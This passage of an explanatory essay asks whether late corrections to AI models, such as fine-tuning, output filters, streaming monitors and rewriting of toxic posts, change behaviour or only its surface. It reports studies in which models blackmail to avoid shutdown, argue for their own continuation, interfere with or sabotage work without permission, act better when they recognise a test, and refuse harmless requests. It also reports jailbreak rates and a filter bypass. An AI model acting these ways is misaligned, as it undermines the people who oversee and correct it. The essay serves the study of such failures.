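An earlier attempt to remove the tendency, using ten thousand examples of good behaviour in similar situations, had left most of it in place. This suggests that it was more than a weak habit. The earlier attempt used ten times as much text as the successful one. Both came at the same stage of training, so timing can't explain why their results differed, but the content of the answers might.

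A defender of the original argument could reply that training on a revised answer isn't really late, because it happens before the decisions being tested. But as with RLHF and DPO, the argument would then apply only to corrections that never change the weights.

Another reply is that the training changed what the model writes before it acts, and the action follows from the text. Before training, models that chose blackmail often called it an ethical gray area and then put their goal first. After training on the advice set, one model listed five options, rejected blackmail as a betrayal of basic ethics and accepted the shutdown. This resembles the SHALLOWDEFEND experiments, where the written decision largely determined the reply. Even if the training works this way, it changed what the model did as well as what it wrote. Having the trained model act without first writing any reasoning would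 show how much the action depends on the text.

The training examples contained only the explanation the user sees, with no private reasoning trace. Any change in the model's deliberation therefore had to generalise from those explanations.

### Training close to the test

The same research includes an example of surface correction. Anthropic reports that training on dilemmas similar to the honeypots reduced misbehaviour in the honeypots but did not improve results on the held-out assessment. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much elsewhere.

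Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on this kind of data. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained without such data.

Both models also often recognised the tests. Anthropic therefore didn't trust Haiku 4.5's results on an expanded version of the honeypots to represent what the model would do in a real emergency, and it withheld the full results from the system card, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes a steering experiment that suppressed the internal features that responded to artificial scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 then misbehaved more in some cases, so some of its good behaviour had depended on recognising a test, though it remained at least as well aligned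 as its predecessors. The same experiment should be run on the model trained on advice, which may also have recognised the honeypots even though its training was less similar to them.

*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė and colleagues, 2026) argues that no behavioural test can settle the matter. It imagines an email agent that must keep messages confidential but could close a stalled deal by forwarding one. One version never forwards anything, and another forwards a message only when nobody would notice. The two behave identically whenever a grader would catch the leak. When the grader would miss it, the second version closes the deal and earns more reward.

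As they acknowledge, the part of their argument about reward doesn't apply to fine-tuning on revised answers, because such training doesn't penalize violations. But the training data still contain no evidence about what a model does when nobody can notice, which limits what the honeypots can establish. This limit applies just as much to a model that learned good behaviour from the start, so it is no reason to think that late corrections are more superficial than early ones.

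New scenarios have also revealed failures that did not appear in the original honeypots. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, had models work on a fictional project that removes a model's ability to report on itself. In 20 runs per model, no Claude model secretly sabotaged the work, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 11 times. But Opus 4.5 interfered openly without permission in 8 runs and Opus 4.6 in 13, even though Anthropic had applied the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* to both. The rates for Opus 4.5 and Gemini may be inflated because the researchers refined the scenario mainly against those two models.

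### Reasons in smaller experiments

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested the value of reasons outside Anthropic with a deliberately trivial habit. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics answers in which the final result appears in a box, then asked it about other subjects, such as gifts. These are the shares of answers with a box:

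| Training examples | Boxed answers outside mathematics |
|---|---|
| Boxed answers only | 10.3% |
| With a neutral sentence about a set of problems | 62.5% |
| With the sentence "I always put my final answer in" a box | 94.5% |

The stated policy made the habit spread almost everywhere. But the neutral sentence, with no mention of boxes, produced about 62% of that gain, and de la Fuente and Conmy can't explain why. So when answers with reasons generalise better than bare examples, some of the improvement may not come from the reasons. *Teaching Claude Why* would be more convincing with a similar control, such as answers lengthened with careful but irrelevant reasoning.

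Including reasons in training answers can make bad behaviour generalise further too. In another experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B to argue against being shut down. Rewriting the training answers to make the model's own stake more explicit strengthened this behaviour in 36 new scenarios. In one, the model was a university help-desk assistant. The user wanted only a short incident note, but the model kept recommending that the university keep it running.

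### Documents and stories about good behaviour

Kutasov and colleagues also taught principles without conversations, using synthetic document training, in which a model learns from generated texts that resemble ordinary pretraining data. Their texts included blog posts, podcast transcripts and academic papers about Claude's constitution, along with stories about AIs that behave well. The researchers trained a base model on these texts and then on a small, general set of chats.

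Training on a large set of documents that emphasised the stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the texts weren't about blackmail. These figures aren't comparable with the 22% and 1% above, which are averages over three honeypots for a finished assistant. In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories describe an AI setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation, and they narrate its thoughts as well as its actions. The researchers don't know whether that focus matters or whether any stories about kind AIs would have the same effect.

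Models that recalled more of the constitution also gave better answers to open questions and blackmailed less, which suggests that they did not simply memorise such documents. Yet the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, and the difference persisted in Opus 4.5. Slocum and colleagues' model was similarly inconsistent about its false law of gravity.

Training on documents doesn't correct any particular answer, and here it came before the model learned to be an assistant. It shows that a model can learn principles from text that contains no example of the tested behaviour. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach further.

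### Whether the gains last

Kutasov and colleagues used four versions of a smaller Claude model to test whether the gains survive reinforcement learning. One version had only general fine-tuning. The other three were also trained on the constitutional documents, and two of those had better chat data. All four then went through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The versions that started out better aligned kept their lead, both in avoiding bad behaviour and in showing admirable behaviour. This was a fairly easy test, because the rewards encouraged the same kind of behaviour as the documents. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards favoured cheating.

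OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less durable effects. OpenAI trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose good actions, then trained it to reason about mathematics and code. On agentic tests, it was no better on average than a model not trained on the documents. On most chat tests, documents about badly behaved AIs helped about as much as documents about good ones. But the documents described particular scenarios and didn't explain a constitution, and the model had no safety training afterwards.

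Harmless further training can also undo a correction. De la Fuente and Conmy further trained a Qwen3-32B model that Li and colleagues had fine-tuned on Claude's answers to reduce murder and data theft in simulated scenarios. The new training data consisted of ordinary requests with answers written by Qwen itself. At the worst point, the model had lost 88% of its improvement. A version trained on documents before the fine-tuning lost 39%. The new data contained no bad behaviour, so the old tendency had probably survived the correction. But training on Qwen's own answers may have pulled the model back towards its original behaviour in general. Each figure comes from a single training run.

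The order of training mattered here as well. Adding Qwen's answers after the fine-tuning restored some of the lost scientific ability but weakened the good behaviour, while mixing them in from the start preserved both. In the insecure-code experiments, later good conversations had likewise outweighed earlier bad examples. A correction can benefit from coming last, but any further training can weaken it in turn.

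Rewards for good answers can have lasting effects too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, added a small amount of training on traits such as honesty and openness to correction. The model did better on 44 of 53 tests outside the training data than one given the same amount of ordinary reinforcement learning. Training on health conversations alone also reduced deception and reward hacking in other areas.

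The researchers then fine-tuned the model on bad medical advice. It became somewhat worse at health questions, but its behaviour on other subjects declined far less than a comparison model's. The comparison model in this test had received no reinforcement learning, so some of the resilience may come from reinforcement learning in general and not from the traits this model was rewarded for.

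## Filters that block an answer during or after generation

An output filter leaves the model unchanged, unlike training on revised answers, so it shows what late correction can achieve without improving the model.

### Checking the whole answer or each token

In full detection, the filter reads the answer once it is complete. The company running the model can show the text as the model writes it and withdraw any answer the filter flags, but by then the reader has seen the whole answer. The company can instead hold the text back until the check is done, but then every reader has to wait, including the many whose answers are harmless.

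Streaming detection checks the answer as it is generated, token by token or in small batches, and can stop the model partway. This is hard because the filter has to judge unfinished text. An answer about poaching may begin by saying that poaching is illegal and hurts local communities, then give a guide for people who want to do it anyway. A filter trained only on complete answers has not been trained to judge the opening without the guide.

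In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained a filter based on Qwen2.5-7B on complete answers. The filter passed 93% of harmless answers when it checked them whole, but only 63% when it checked them as they grew.

### A monitor trained for unfinished text

To train a better filter, Li and colleagues built a dataset of about 29,000 requests and answers with a label for every word. A language model first marked each sentence as harmful or harmless. The researchers then labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in the harmful sentences as harmful, leaving out words such as "of" and "but". About a third of the words in harmful answers were labelled harmful.

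Their streaming monitor, also based on Qwen2.5, learns by reducing

L = α L_token + (1 − α) L_answer + β L_logic.

The first term counts its errors on single tokens, and the second its errors on whole answers. The constants α and β set how much each term matters. The third term penalises contradictions between the two kinds of judgment. If *h* is the probability the monitor gives to the whole answer being harmful, and *m* is the score of its most suspicious token, then

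L_logic = −ln(1 − h + hm).

When *h* is 0.9, the penalty rises from about 0.09 (−ln 0.91) if *m* is 0.9 to about 1.27 (−ln 0.28) if *m* is 0.2. Training therefore pushes the monitor to find at least one token that reveals a harmful answer. In use, the monitor evaluates only individual tokens and stops the answer after *k* suspicious ones (four in the main tests).

A higher *k* stops fewer harmless answers but misses more harmful ones. When Li and colleagues raised it from 1 to 10, the share of stopped answers that were harmful rose from about 84% to 98%, while the share of harmful answers that the monitor caught fell from about 99% to 91%. They suggest a low *k* for a children's service and a higher one for customer support.

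The monitor's macro F1 score was between 95.6% and 97.9%, depending on its size. Macro F1 accounts for both missed harmful answers and false alarms, and gives equal weight to the harmful and harmless groups. On average, the monitor stopped a harmful answer after processing 18% of it. It stopped about half of harmful answers within the first 10% of their tokens and over 80% within the first 30%.

The test was easier than real use would be. Li and colleagues began with 29,564 harmless answers but kept only 16,245, dropping any that contained a sentence the language model had marked as harmful. The dropped answers were the ones most likely to cause false alarms.

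Harmful answers also made up 44% of the dataset, but they are presumably much rarer in a public service. The largest version of the monitor caught 97.2% of harmful answers and wrongly stopped 2.3% of harmless ones. If one answer in a thousand were harmful, the monitor would catch 97 of the 100 harmful answers in every 100,000 and stop about 2,300 harmless ones.

### What the reader has already seen

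Suppose a model writes a harmful answer of 500 tokens, which is roughly the average length of the harmful answers in the dataset, at 50 tokens per second. The reader's experience depends on when the filter runs and when the text appears:

| Arrangement | Tokens the reader sees | Wait for the first word |
|---|---|---|
| Check at the end, text shown as the model writes it | 500 | none |
| Streaming check that stops the answer at 18% | 90 | none |
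| Streaming check, display running 50 tokens behind | 40 | 1 second |
| Check at the end, display delayed until it is done | 0 | 10 seconds |

The 90 tokens are an average. The monitor would stop half of such answers by about the 50th token, but it would let up to a fifth of them run past the 150th.

The harm 90 tokens can do depends on the text. Instructions for making a poison may still be in the introduction at that point, but an insult in the first line has already reached its target. In the hiring example, a streaming filter for disrespectful remarks would stop the sentence about Ruth, but only after the employer has read "Interview Tom."

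### A filter in commercial use

Anthropic protects its Claude models with filters called constitutional classifiers. It trains them on examples generated from written rules, which might allow help with chemistry homework but not with making chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, attempts to get past Claude's safety training succeeded 86% of the time without the first version of the filter and 4.4% of the time with it. That version required 23.7% more computation and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests.

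Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe its successor, which works in two stages. A probe follows every exchange while the model writes, reading activations that the model computes anyway. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a second classifier, made by fine-tuning a small Claude model, reads the request together with the answer so far. The system then combines the two scores:

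z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier.

If the combined score is too high, the system blocks everything that follows.

The probe also has to judge unfinished answers, but Cunningham and colleagues trained it without labels for single words. Their labels cover whole exchanges, so the innocent opening of a harmful answer counts as harmful too. To deal with this, they gave the error at each token *t* the weight

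wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ),

where *z* is the probe's score, averaged over the last 16 tokens, and the sum covers every position in the answer. If the scores at three positions are −2, 0 and 3, the weights are about 0.6%, 4.7% and 94.7%. Training then bears almost entirely on the third position, and the probe can go on scoring the opening as harmless at almost no cost.

In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, which records a filter's verdicts without acting on them. Out of every 100,000 requests, the probe sent about 5,500 to the second stage, and the system flagged 50. Anthropic's summary describes this 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. Some of the 50 may have warranted refusal, so the rate of false alarms could be lower. The system adds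 about 1% to the computation required. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts to defeat it.

This filter can assess the request before the model has written anything, using both the text and the model's internal state. But it leaves the model unchanged, just as a check on the finished answer does, so acting earlier in a response doesn't make the correction any deeper.

### Who gets the false alarms

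A filter that rarely blocks harmless questions on average can still block them often for some users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version of the filter wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26.05% of those in the much harder GPQA. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that the small ones weren't good enough at chemistry.

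False alarms became a bigger issue when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Its filters cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a filter flags a request, a less capable Claude model answers instead. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% above, because a session can contain many requests and these filters cover a much wider range of requests.

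Many of these false alarms were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the filter blocks to reduce the chance of missing a dangerous one. This margin covered almost all of biology. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that harmless requests set off the filters and that some sessions stopped mid-task.

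The company then rewrote the filter's rules and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. For the next version of the model, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the cybersecurity filter intervened about 60% less often per session in the company's coding tool. Part of this second drop comes from a policy change that lets users search for software vulnerabilities with the model.

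Developers can change a filter quickly because it is separate from the model. In June, after researchers at Amazon reported a way past the cybersecurity filter, Anthropic trained a new one within about two weeks. The new filter blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine programming.

### Topics that vanish between reasoning and answer

Readers usually can't tell what a company has kept from them. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, is easier to check because it returns its reasoning trace with its answer. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked the model in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from an archive of articles that the Chinese authorities had censored. For comparison, they added 20 topics unrelated to China, such as the 2021 Suez Canal blockage.

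They distinguish two types of suppression. In the first, the user gets neither a trace nor an answer. This happened with 12 topics, of which four produced the error message "Content Exists Risk" and eight produced an empty reply. In the second, the trace discusses the topic, but the answer is about something else and contains none of the topic's keywords. This happened with 72 topics, or 11%.

None of the 20 comparison topics showed either type. By itself this isn't strong evidence, because 20 topics would all escape a suppression rate of 11% about one time in ten. Qiu and colleagues therefore also gave each topic a relevance score:

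relevance = 100 × (topic keywords in the answer) / (topic keywords in the trace).

If the trace contains four of the keywords and the answer contains one, the score is 25. Scores were lower for the sensitive topics than for the comparison topics, both for particular events (p = 0.001) and for general themes (p = 0.029).

For nearly all of the 99 topics with the most censored articles, the trace contained more of the keywords than the answer did. The model generates the answer with the trace in its context, so a lack of information can't explain why the answer leaves out something the trace contains.

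However, the keywords come from the question, so a trace that only restates the question will contain them. The count therefore shows that the topic was present and then dropped out, but it is weaker evidence of whether the model knew the censored facts.

In another test, Qiu and colleagues gave each trace to a related model, DeepSeek-V3, and treated its reply as the answer that R1's reasoning should have led to. On 52 topics about particular events, V3's reply included the word "transparency" and R1's answer did not. But V3 is a different model, and the words that R1 most often left out include "comment" and "objective", which may have come from passages where R1 was planning how to reply.

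### Learned omission or a separate filter

A company can train a model to avoid a topic, so that the omission comes from the weights, or it can put a filter between the model and the user to block the topic. The error message suggests a filter, because the service rejected the request without returning any text.

A filter that only deletes text can't have produced the 72 fluent answers about something else. Either the model had learned to change the subject or some other system replaced its answer. Qiu and colleagues note that DeepSeek's publications don't make clear whether anything intervenes between the trace and the answer. Their audit can show that a topic in the trace is missing from the answer, but not what removed it.

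A better test would run the same weights on a computer that DeepSeek doesn't control and ask the same questions. This is possible because DeepSeek has published the weights. Any omission that remained would have to come from the model. The nearest evidence is mixed. When Fortune (2025) ran a small version of R1 on a laptop, it answered questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre and gave information about Xi Jinping that the online version withheld. But Qiu and colleagues cite a study by Naseh and colleagues that found far more censorship in other small versions than they had found in the full model. The small versions are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1, so they can't settle the question for R1 itself.

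Learned omission seems possible. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* reports that another Chinese model, Qwen3, usually gives false answers to a censored question but sometimes gives a true one. This suggests that it has the knowledge and has learned not to use it. Slanted pretraining data can also slant answers without any omission, and Fortune (2026) describes research in *Nature* on how Chinese propaganda gets into such data. But slanted data can't easily explain an answer that drops a topic the trace has just discussed.

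The argument about late correction should treat filters and learned omissions separately, because switching off a filter restores the missing text at once, while a learned omission is part of the model's behaviour, like the refusals that safety training produces. Changing it would require more training or a change to the model's activations or prompt.

### Preventing harm and correcting a model

Fable 5 shows unusually clearly that a filter doesn't correct a model. Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with some of the filters lifted, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. In tests of hacking tasks, the filters kept Fable 5 from making any progress. Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity abilities of any model at the time, by Anthropic's account. Anthropic measured how often Mythos 5 misbehaved and expected Fable 5 to be similar because the two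 are the same model.

The critics of late oversight are therefore right that filters correct only the surface. But a surface correction prevents all of the harm when that harm depends entirely on someone reading the text, as with instructions for making a poison.

A filter can prevent more than safety training does. The first constitutional classifiers stopped most of the jailbreak attempts that had got past Claude's training. Testers designed those attempts to defeat the training, so the training's failure rate in the test doesn't show how often it would fail in ordinary use, but the filter is meant to stop such attempts.

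Much less of the harm to Ruth is in the text. A filter would let through a polite answer that calls Tom the closer fit, and a rewriter that softened the wording wouldn't change the choice. Ruth still wouldn't have an interview even if a filter detected the bias and blocked the answer.

Filters also fail when they run after the harm is done, though they can still prevent harm after the model has made its decision. If an answer is withdrawn after someone has read it, the reader still knows what it said. If the model works as an agent and has already emailed Ruth a rejection, a filter that checks the record afterwards can only report it. A filter that checks each action before the agent carries it out could still stop the email, even after the model has chosen to send it.

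Developers can also use what a filter catches to correct a model later, by training on it. Anthropic keeps business customers' exchanges with Fable 5 for 30 days, partly to reduce false alarms, but says it won't train new Claude models on them, so they improve only the filter. Li and colleagues did use their monitor for training. They compared ordinary DPO with DPO that used the monitor's scores to show which tokens made the worse answer harmful, applying both to a version of Llama-3.1-8B without safety training. GPT-4.1 then rated how harmless the answers were, from 1 to 10. Compared with ordinary DPO, using the monitor's scores raised the rating for emotional harm from 2.6 to 7.2 but lowered it for physical harm from 5.7 to 3.9.

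## Rewriting hostile posts and comments

A filter can only pass or block a hostile comment, while a rewriting program can publish it in milder words. The opinion is still a person's, and the program usually corrects the comment after that person has finished writing it.

Researchers call this text detoxification. It means rewriting a toxic text, often a single sentence from social media, to remove the abuse but keep the content. PAN's *Multilingual Text Detoxification (TextDetox) 2025* (2025) sets out the rules of a competition to do this in 15 languages. In one of its English examples, a rude order to delete a page and be quiet becomes "delete the page", which keeps the demand for deletion.

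### Scoring a rewrite

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Text Detoxification*, give each rewrite three scores. The toxicity score *T* is 1 if a classifier finds the rewrite non-toxic and 0 if it doesn't. The similarity score *S* measures how closely the rewrite matches the original in meaning. The fluency score *F* is 1 if another classifier accepts the rewrite as grammatical English and 0 otherwise. Over *n* sentences, the joint score is

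J = (1/n) Σ TᵢSᵢFᵢ.

A rewrite that is still toxic therefore scores zero, however faithful it is.

Suppose a resident writes, "Only an idiot would close the library on Saturdays." These are invented scores for three possible outputs:

| Output | T | S | F | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original, unchanged | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Closing the library on Saturdays is a bad idea." | 1 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.85 |
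| "I can see why the library should close on Saturdays." | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

The last output is perfectly polite, but it loses points because the resident opposes the closure. Yu and colleagues also instruct their model to keep the original viewpoint and emotional tone. Their system is meant to preserve the opinion, so finding it in the output can't show that the correction came too late to change it.

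On 671 test sentences, Yu and colleagues compared their own model with two earlier systems and with rewrites by people:

| Rewriter | Non-toxic | Similarity | Fluent | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.5% | 0.77 | 88.2% | 0.65 |
| DetoxLLM | 95.4% | 0.59 | 97.6% | 0.55 |
| YOPO | 82.3% | 0.89 | 87.0% | 0.63 |
| Yu and colleagues' Llama-3.1-8B | 96.0% | 0.82 | 88.4% | 0.70 |

DetoxLLM removed the toxicity but lost much of the meaning, while YOPO kept the meaning but left more than a sixth of its outputs toxic. The new model beat the human rewriters on the joint score, but this doesn't show that its rewrites are better, because Yu and colleagues had trained it with a reward for low toxicity and high similarity, which is close to what the test measures.

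### Removing tweets or rephrasing them

A platform that deletes a toxic post also deletes whatever else the post says. In *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2024) measured this loss on 5 million US political tweets. A Google classifier gave each tweet a toxicity score from 0 to 1. A language model then turned each tweet into a vector of 768 numbers, so that tweets with similar meanings lie close together. The researchers simulated the removal of toxic tweets and compared the vectors before and after.

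They used the Bhattacharyya distance, which compares two bell-shaped distributions. In one dimension it is

D = (μ₁ − μ₂)² / (8σ²) + ½ ln [σ² / (σ₁σ₂)],

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the averages before and after removal, σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations, and σ² is the mean of the two variances. The left-hand term grows when the average tweet changes, and the right-hand term grows when the spread changes. If removal moves the average from 0 to 1 and cuts the variance from 4 to 1, then σ² is 2.5 and D = 0.05 + 0.11 = 0.16. The full version does the same for all 768 dimensions together.

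Removing every tweet with a toxicity score above 0.8 took out 3% of the sample. This distorted the discussion about as much as deleting four of its 67 topics at random, although four topics make up 6% of the tweets. Removing 3% of the tweets at random had no effect. About 96% of the distortion came from the change in spread, so the remaining tweets were more alike. Insults against politicians lost the most tweets, and discussions of racism, Donald Trump and Black Lives Matter also lost many.

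Habibi and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini rephrase every tweet with a toxicity score above 0.5. Average toxicity fell from 0.71 to 0.26, and rephrasing the tweets distorted the discussion less than deleting them. In one example, a user swears at the Mexican government and accuses it of ruining a beautiful country. The rephrased tweet makes the same accusation without the swearing.

The vectors of the original and rephrased tweets had an average cosine similarity of 0.97. Even a poor paraphrase might score quite high, though, because much of what these vectors encode is common to all texts, as Habibi and colleagues point out when they reject cosine similarity as a measure of distortion.

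For the most toxic tweets, rephrasing had almost no advantage over removal. If a tweet contains only an insult, a harmless paraphrase has to say something else, so the original content is lost just as it would be if the tweet were removed. The advantage grew when the researchers lowered the toxicity threshold and included tweets that mix abuse with an argument. Rephrasing also helped least on topics where a large share of the tweets was toxic.

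The study is a simulation, so it can't show how people would react to seeing their words changed. Habibi and colleagues expect that some would find the changes intrusive or manipulative.

### Hostility without rude words

The competition's rules cover only explicit toxicity, which means obscene or rude words in a sentence that also has neutral content. PAN excludes sarcasm, passive aggression and direct hatred of a group where no neutral content remains, because a rewrite could hardly make the intent behind such texts non-toxic. The competition's high scores therefore come from sentences whose rudeness is fairly easy to separate from their message.

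Habibi and colleagues applied no such restriction, and two of their examples show what can go wrong. In one tweet, the author sarcastically thanks the Auschwitz Museum for its hospitality towards Jews, then adds an antisemitic obscenity. GPT-4o-mini replaced the obscenity with "I have strong feelings about this topic" but kept the sarcastic thanks and a hashtag with Hitler's name. This corrected only the surface, because the contempt is still there in the published text.

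Another tweet accuses the prophet Muhammad of several crimes. This time the rewrite replaces the accusation itself with the statement that people have described him "in various ways, including controversial ones". A late rewrite can thus change the substance of a message, although the tweet's author probably wouldn't accept this one as their own.

Many hostile posts have no harmless version. Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025*, describe how native speakers prepared the test sentences. The Japanese annotator considered 3,488 sentences from an anonymous forum and could rewrite only 600. Some of the rest weren't toxic, but most were toxic throughout. For French, a language model first removed the sentences that nobody could detoxify without drastically changing their content. It rejected about half of the highly toxic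 sentences and 22% of the moderately toxic ones.

In *LLM in the Loop*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to rewrite 11,905 hateful posts and obtained 8,276 rewrites. The model refused the remaining 3,629, even after a second attempt with different instructions. Safety training also makes models refuse some requests they could fulfil, so a refusal doesn't prove that a post has no acceptable paraphrase.

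Their results also raise doubts about the toxicity score. When they deleted only the toxic words, the classifier still rated 35% of the posts toxic, so the hostility was often in the rest of the sentence. It also classified 31% of the original posts as non-toxic, although all of them came from collections of posts labelled as hate speech. A good score from such a classifier is weak evidence that the hatred has gone from the text, and even weaker evidence that the author no longer feels it.

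### Complaints that become too polite

A rewriter can also remove something the reader needs. *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer who complains angrily about a slow delivery. A word filter blocks the message. A very polite rewrite gets through, but the customer service agent misreads it because the anger is missing. A better rewrite removes the insults but keeps the customer recognisably angry.

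They built a collection of such rewrites in Chinese, leaving out hate speech and attacks on groups from the start. Annotators still rejected most of the 5,132 remaining candidates, 2,856 as too toxic and 709 as not toxic. They accepted a language model's rewrite unchanged in only 482 cases and corrected it in the other 1,085.

Wang and colleagues then tested 17 models and had a classifier sort each output as toxic, neutral or polite, where "neutral" means that the original feeling survives without the abuse. Three models show the difficulty:

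| Model | Still toxic | Neutral | Too polite |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 38.5% | 56.8% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o | 18.3% | 67.2% | 14.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 35.0% | 43.4% | 21.5% |

OpenAI's o1 rarely made messages too polite, but it left more than a third of them toxic. GPT-4o produced the highest share of neutral rewrites of all 17 models, but a third of its rewrites were still toxic or too polite. When annotators compared a neutral and a polite rewrite of the same message, they preferred the neutral one in 79 of 100 cases.

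Rewriting can do more harm when the complaint is political. Dang and D'Elia (2025) describe one of the competition's best systems in *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025*. They warn that heavy rewriting can strip a message of its purpose and could silence minorities who use social media to express dissent, the people it should protect.

### Asking people to reconsider before they post

A platform can ask an author to reconsider a post instead of changing it. In *Reconsidering Tweets*, Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021) tested this on Twitter, where all three worked at the time. For six weeks in early 2021, a classifier checked English replies to other users as their authors tried to send them. When it classified a reply as offensive, a randomly chosen half of authors saw a message that displayed their text and let them send, edit or delete it. The other half saw no message. The experiment included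 219,052 users, and nobody saw the message more than twice a day.

Users in the prompted group sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the others (an average of 5.80 against 6.20). They sent about as many replies overall, so the prompt didn't simply discourage people from taking part.

Most prompts failed. To see what authors did when they chose to edit, the researchers compared 100 edited replies with their originals. Combining that sample with the overall figures gives a rough picture of what happens to 100 prompted replies:

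| Outcome | Replies |
|---|---|
| Sent unchanged | 69 |
| Cancelled | 9 |
| Edited and less offensive | 8 |
| Edited but equally offensive | 13 |
| Edited and more offensive | 1 |

The prompt stopped or softened about 17 replies in 100. The edits that made a reply less offensive mostly removed swearing or attacks. Many of the edits that left a reply equally offensive made no real change, and others replaced letters in a swear word with asterisks. Katsaros and colleagues didn't ask whether users had changed their minds about the people they were replying to.

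Some of the effect carried over to later replies. The classifier judged each reply before its author saw any message, so the number of flagged replies measures what people wrote before being asked to reconsider it. The prompted group wrote 212,848 flagged replies and the other group 226,095. The prompted group wrote about 11% fewer when each user's first flagged reply, which came before any prompt, is excluded. By the paper's own counts, 12.9% fewer people in the prompted group reached five flagged replies, though its discussion puts the difference at 20%.

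Katsaros and colleagues interpret this as a change in habits, but some users may have learned what triggers the message and disguised their swear words from the start. If the classifier missed the disguised words, the count would fall without any change in what people meant. The prompt's effect also wore off, as users who saw it repeatedly became more likely to send their replies unchanged.

### Accountability before and after a decision

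The Twitter prompt appears after a user has decided what to say but before they post it. Katsaros and colleagues compared it with no prompt but didn't test one shown before the user started writing, so their experiment can't show whether an earlier prompt would have worked better.

Psychologists have studied that kind of difference in research on accountability, the expectation of having to justify a judgment to someone. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews when this expectation reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. Timing is one of the conditions that matter. If people learn before they form an opinion that they will have to explain it, and don't know their audience's views, they tend to look for flaws in their own reasoning. People who find out only after they have committed themselves tend to put their effort into defending what they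 said.

In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment. Accountability helps only when people respect the audience, don't know its views, and feel no pressure to justify earlier statements. If they know the audience's views, they can just say what it wants to hear.

Suppose an employer reads the CVs of Ruth and Tom. If she knows beforehand that a colleague whose views she doesn't know will ask for her reasons, she may compare the qualifications more carefully. If the colleague asks only after she has chosen Tom, she is more likely to produce a good argument for Tom. Even early accountability doesn't guarantee a fair judgment. Hall (2015), a later review, cites a study that linked accountability to more age stereotyping.

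Tetlock and Mellers, writing for the National Academies about intelligence analysts, say that accountability can change either what analysts say they think or how they actually think. The term "surface correction" relies on the same distinction, which shows that people have this problem too, not only machines.

### From people to models

We can learn very little from the rewriting studies about whether late correction leaves a model's commitments in place. A program that rewrites a published post can't change the author's opinion unless the author reads the result. A platform also can't retrain its users on the rewritten text, as developers can with a model.

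The Twitter experiment comes closer, because the author sees the correction and can respond. The effect on the current reply resembles a model revising its own draft, but the effect on later replies has no direct parallel. People remember being prompted, whereas a critique doesn't normally carry over to a model's next conversation.

A more interesting parallel to the accountability research is Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, where Gemma was much less likely to change an answer when it could see that the answer was its own. People in the same position defend themselves partly because they want to appear consistent and keep the approval of others. A model might have learned the same pattern from human writing, or it might give too much weight to text under its own name. We can't tell which from the similarity in behaviour, so the findings about people are better used to suggest experiments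 than as evidence about models.

One such experiment would use the two CVs. Researchers would tell one copy of a model, before it reads the CVs, that a reviewer with unknown views will ask for its reasons. They would tell a second copy only after it has picked Tom. They would let both copies reconsider, then repeat the test with the ages swapped. If the early warning reduced the effect of age and the late one only produced better arguments for Tom, timing would matter for models much as it does for people.

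## Moving the correction earlier in training

If corrections are shallow because they come late, the same correction should go deeper when a model receives it earlier. Researchers can test this by training several copies of a model and varying when the safety material appears in training. Training from scratch is expensive, so most of these experiments use models much smaller than commercial ones.

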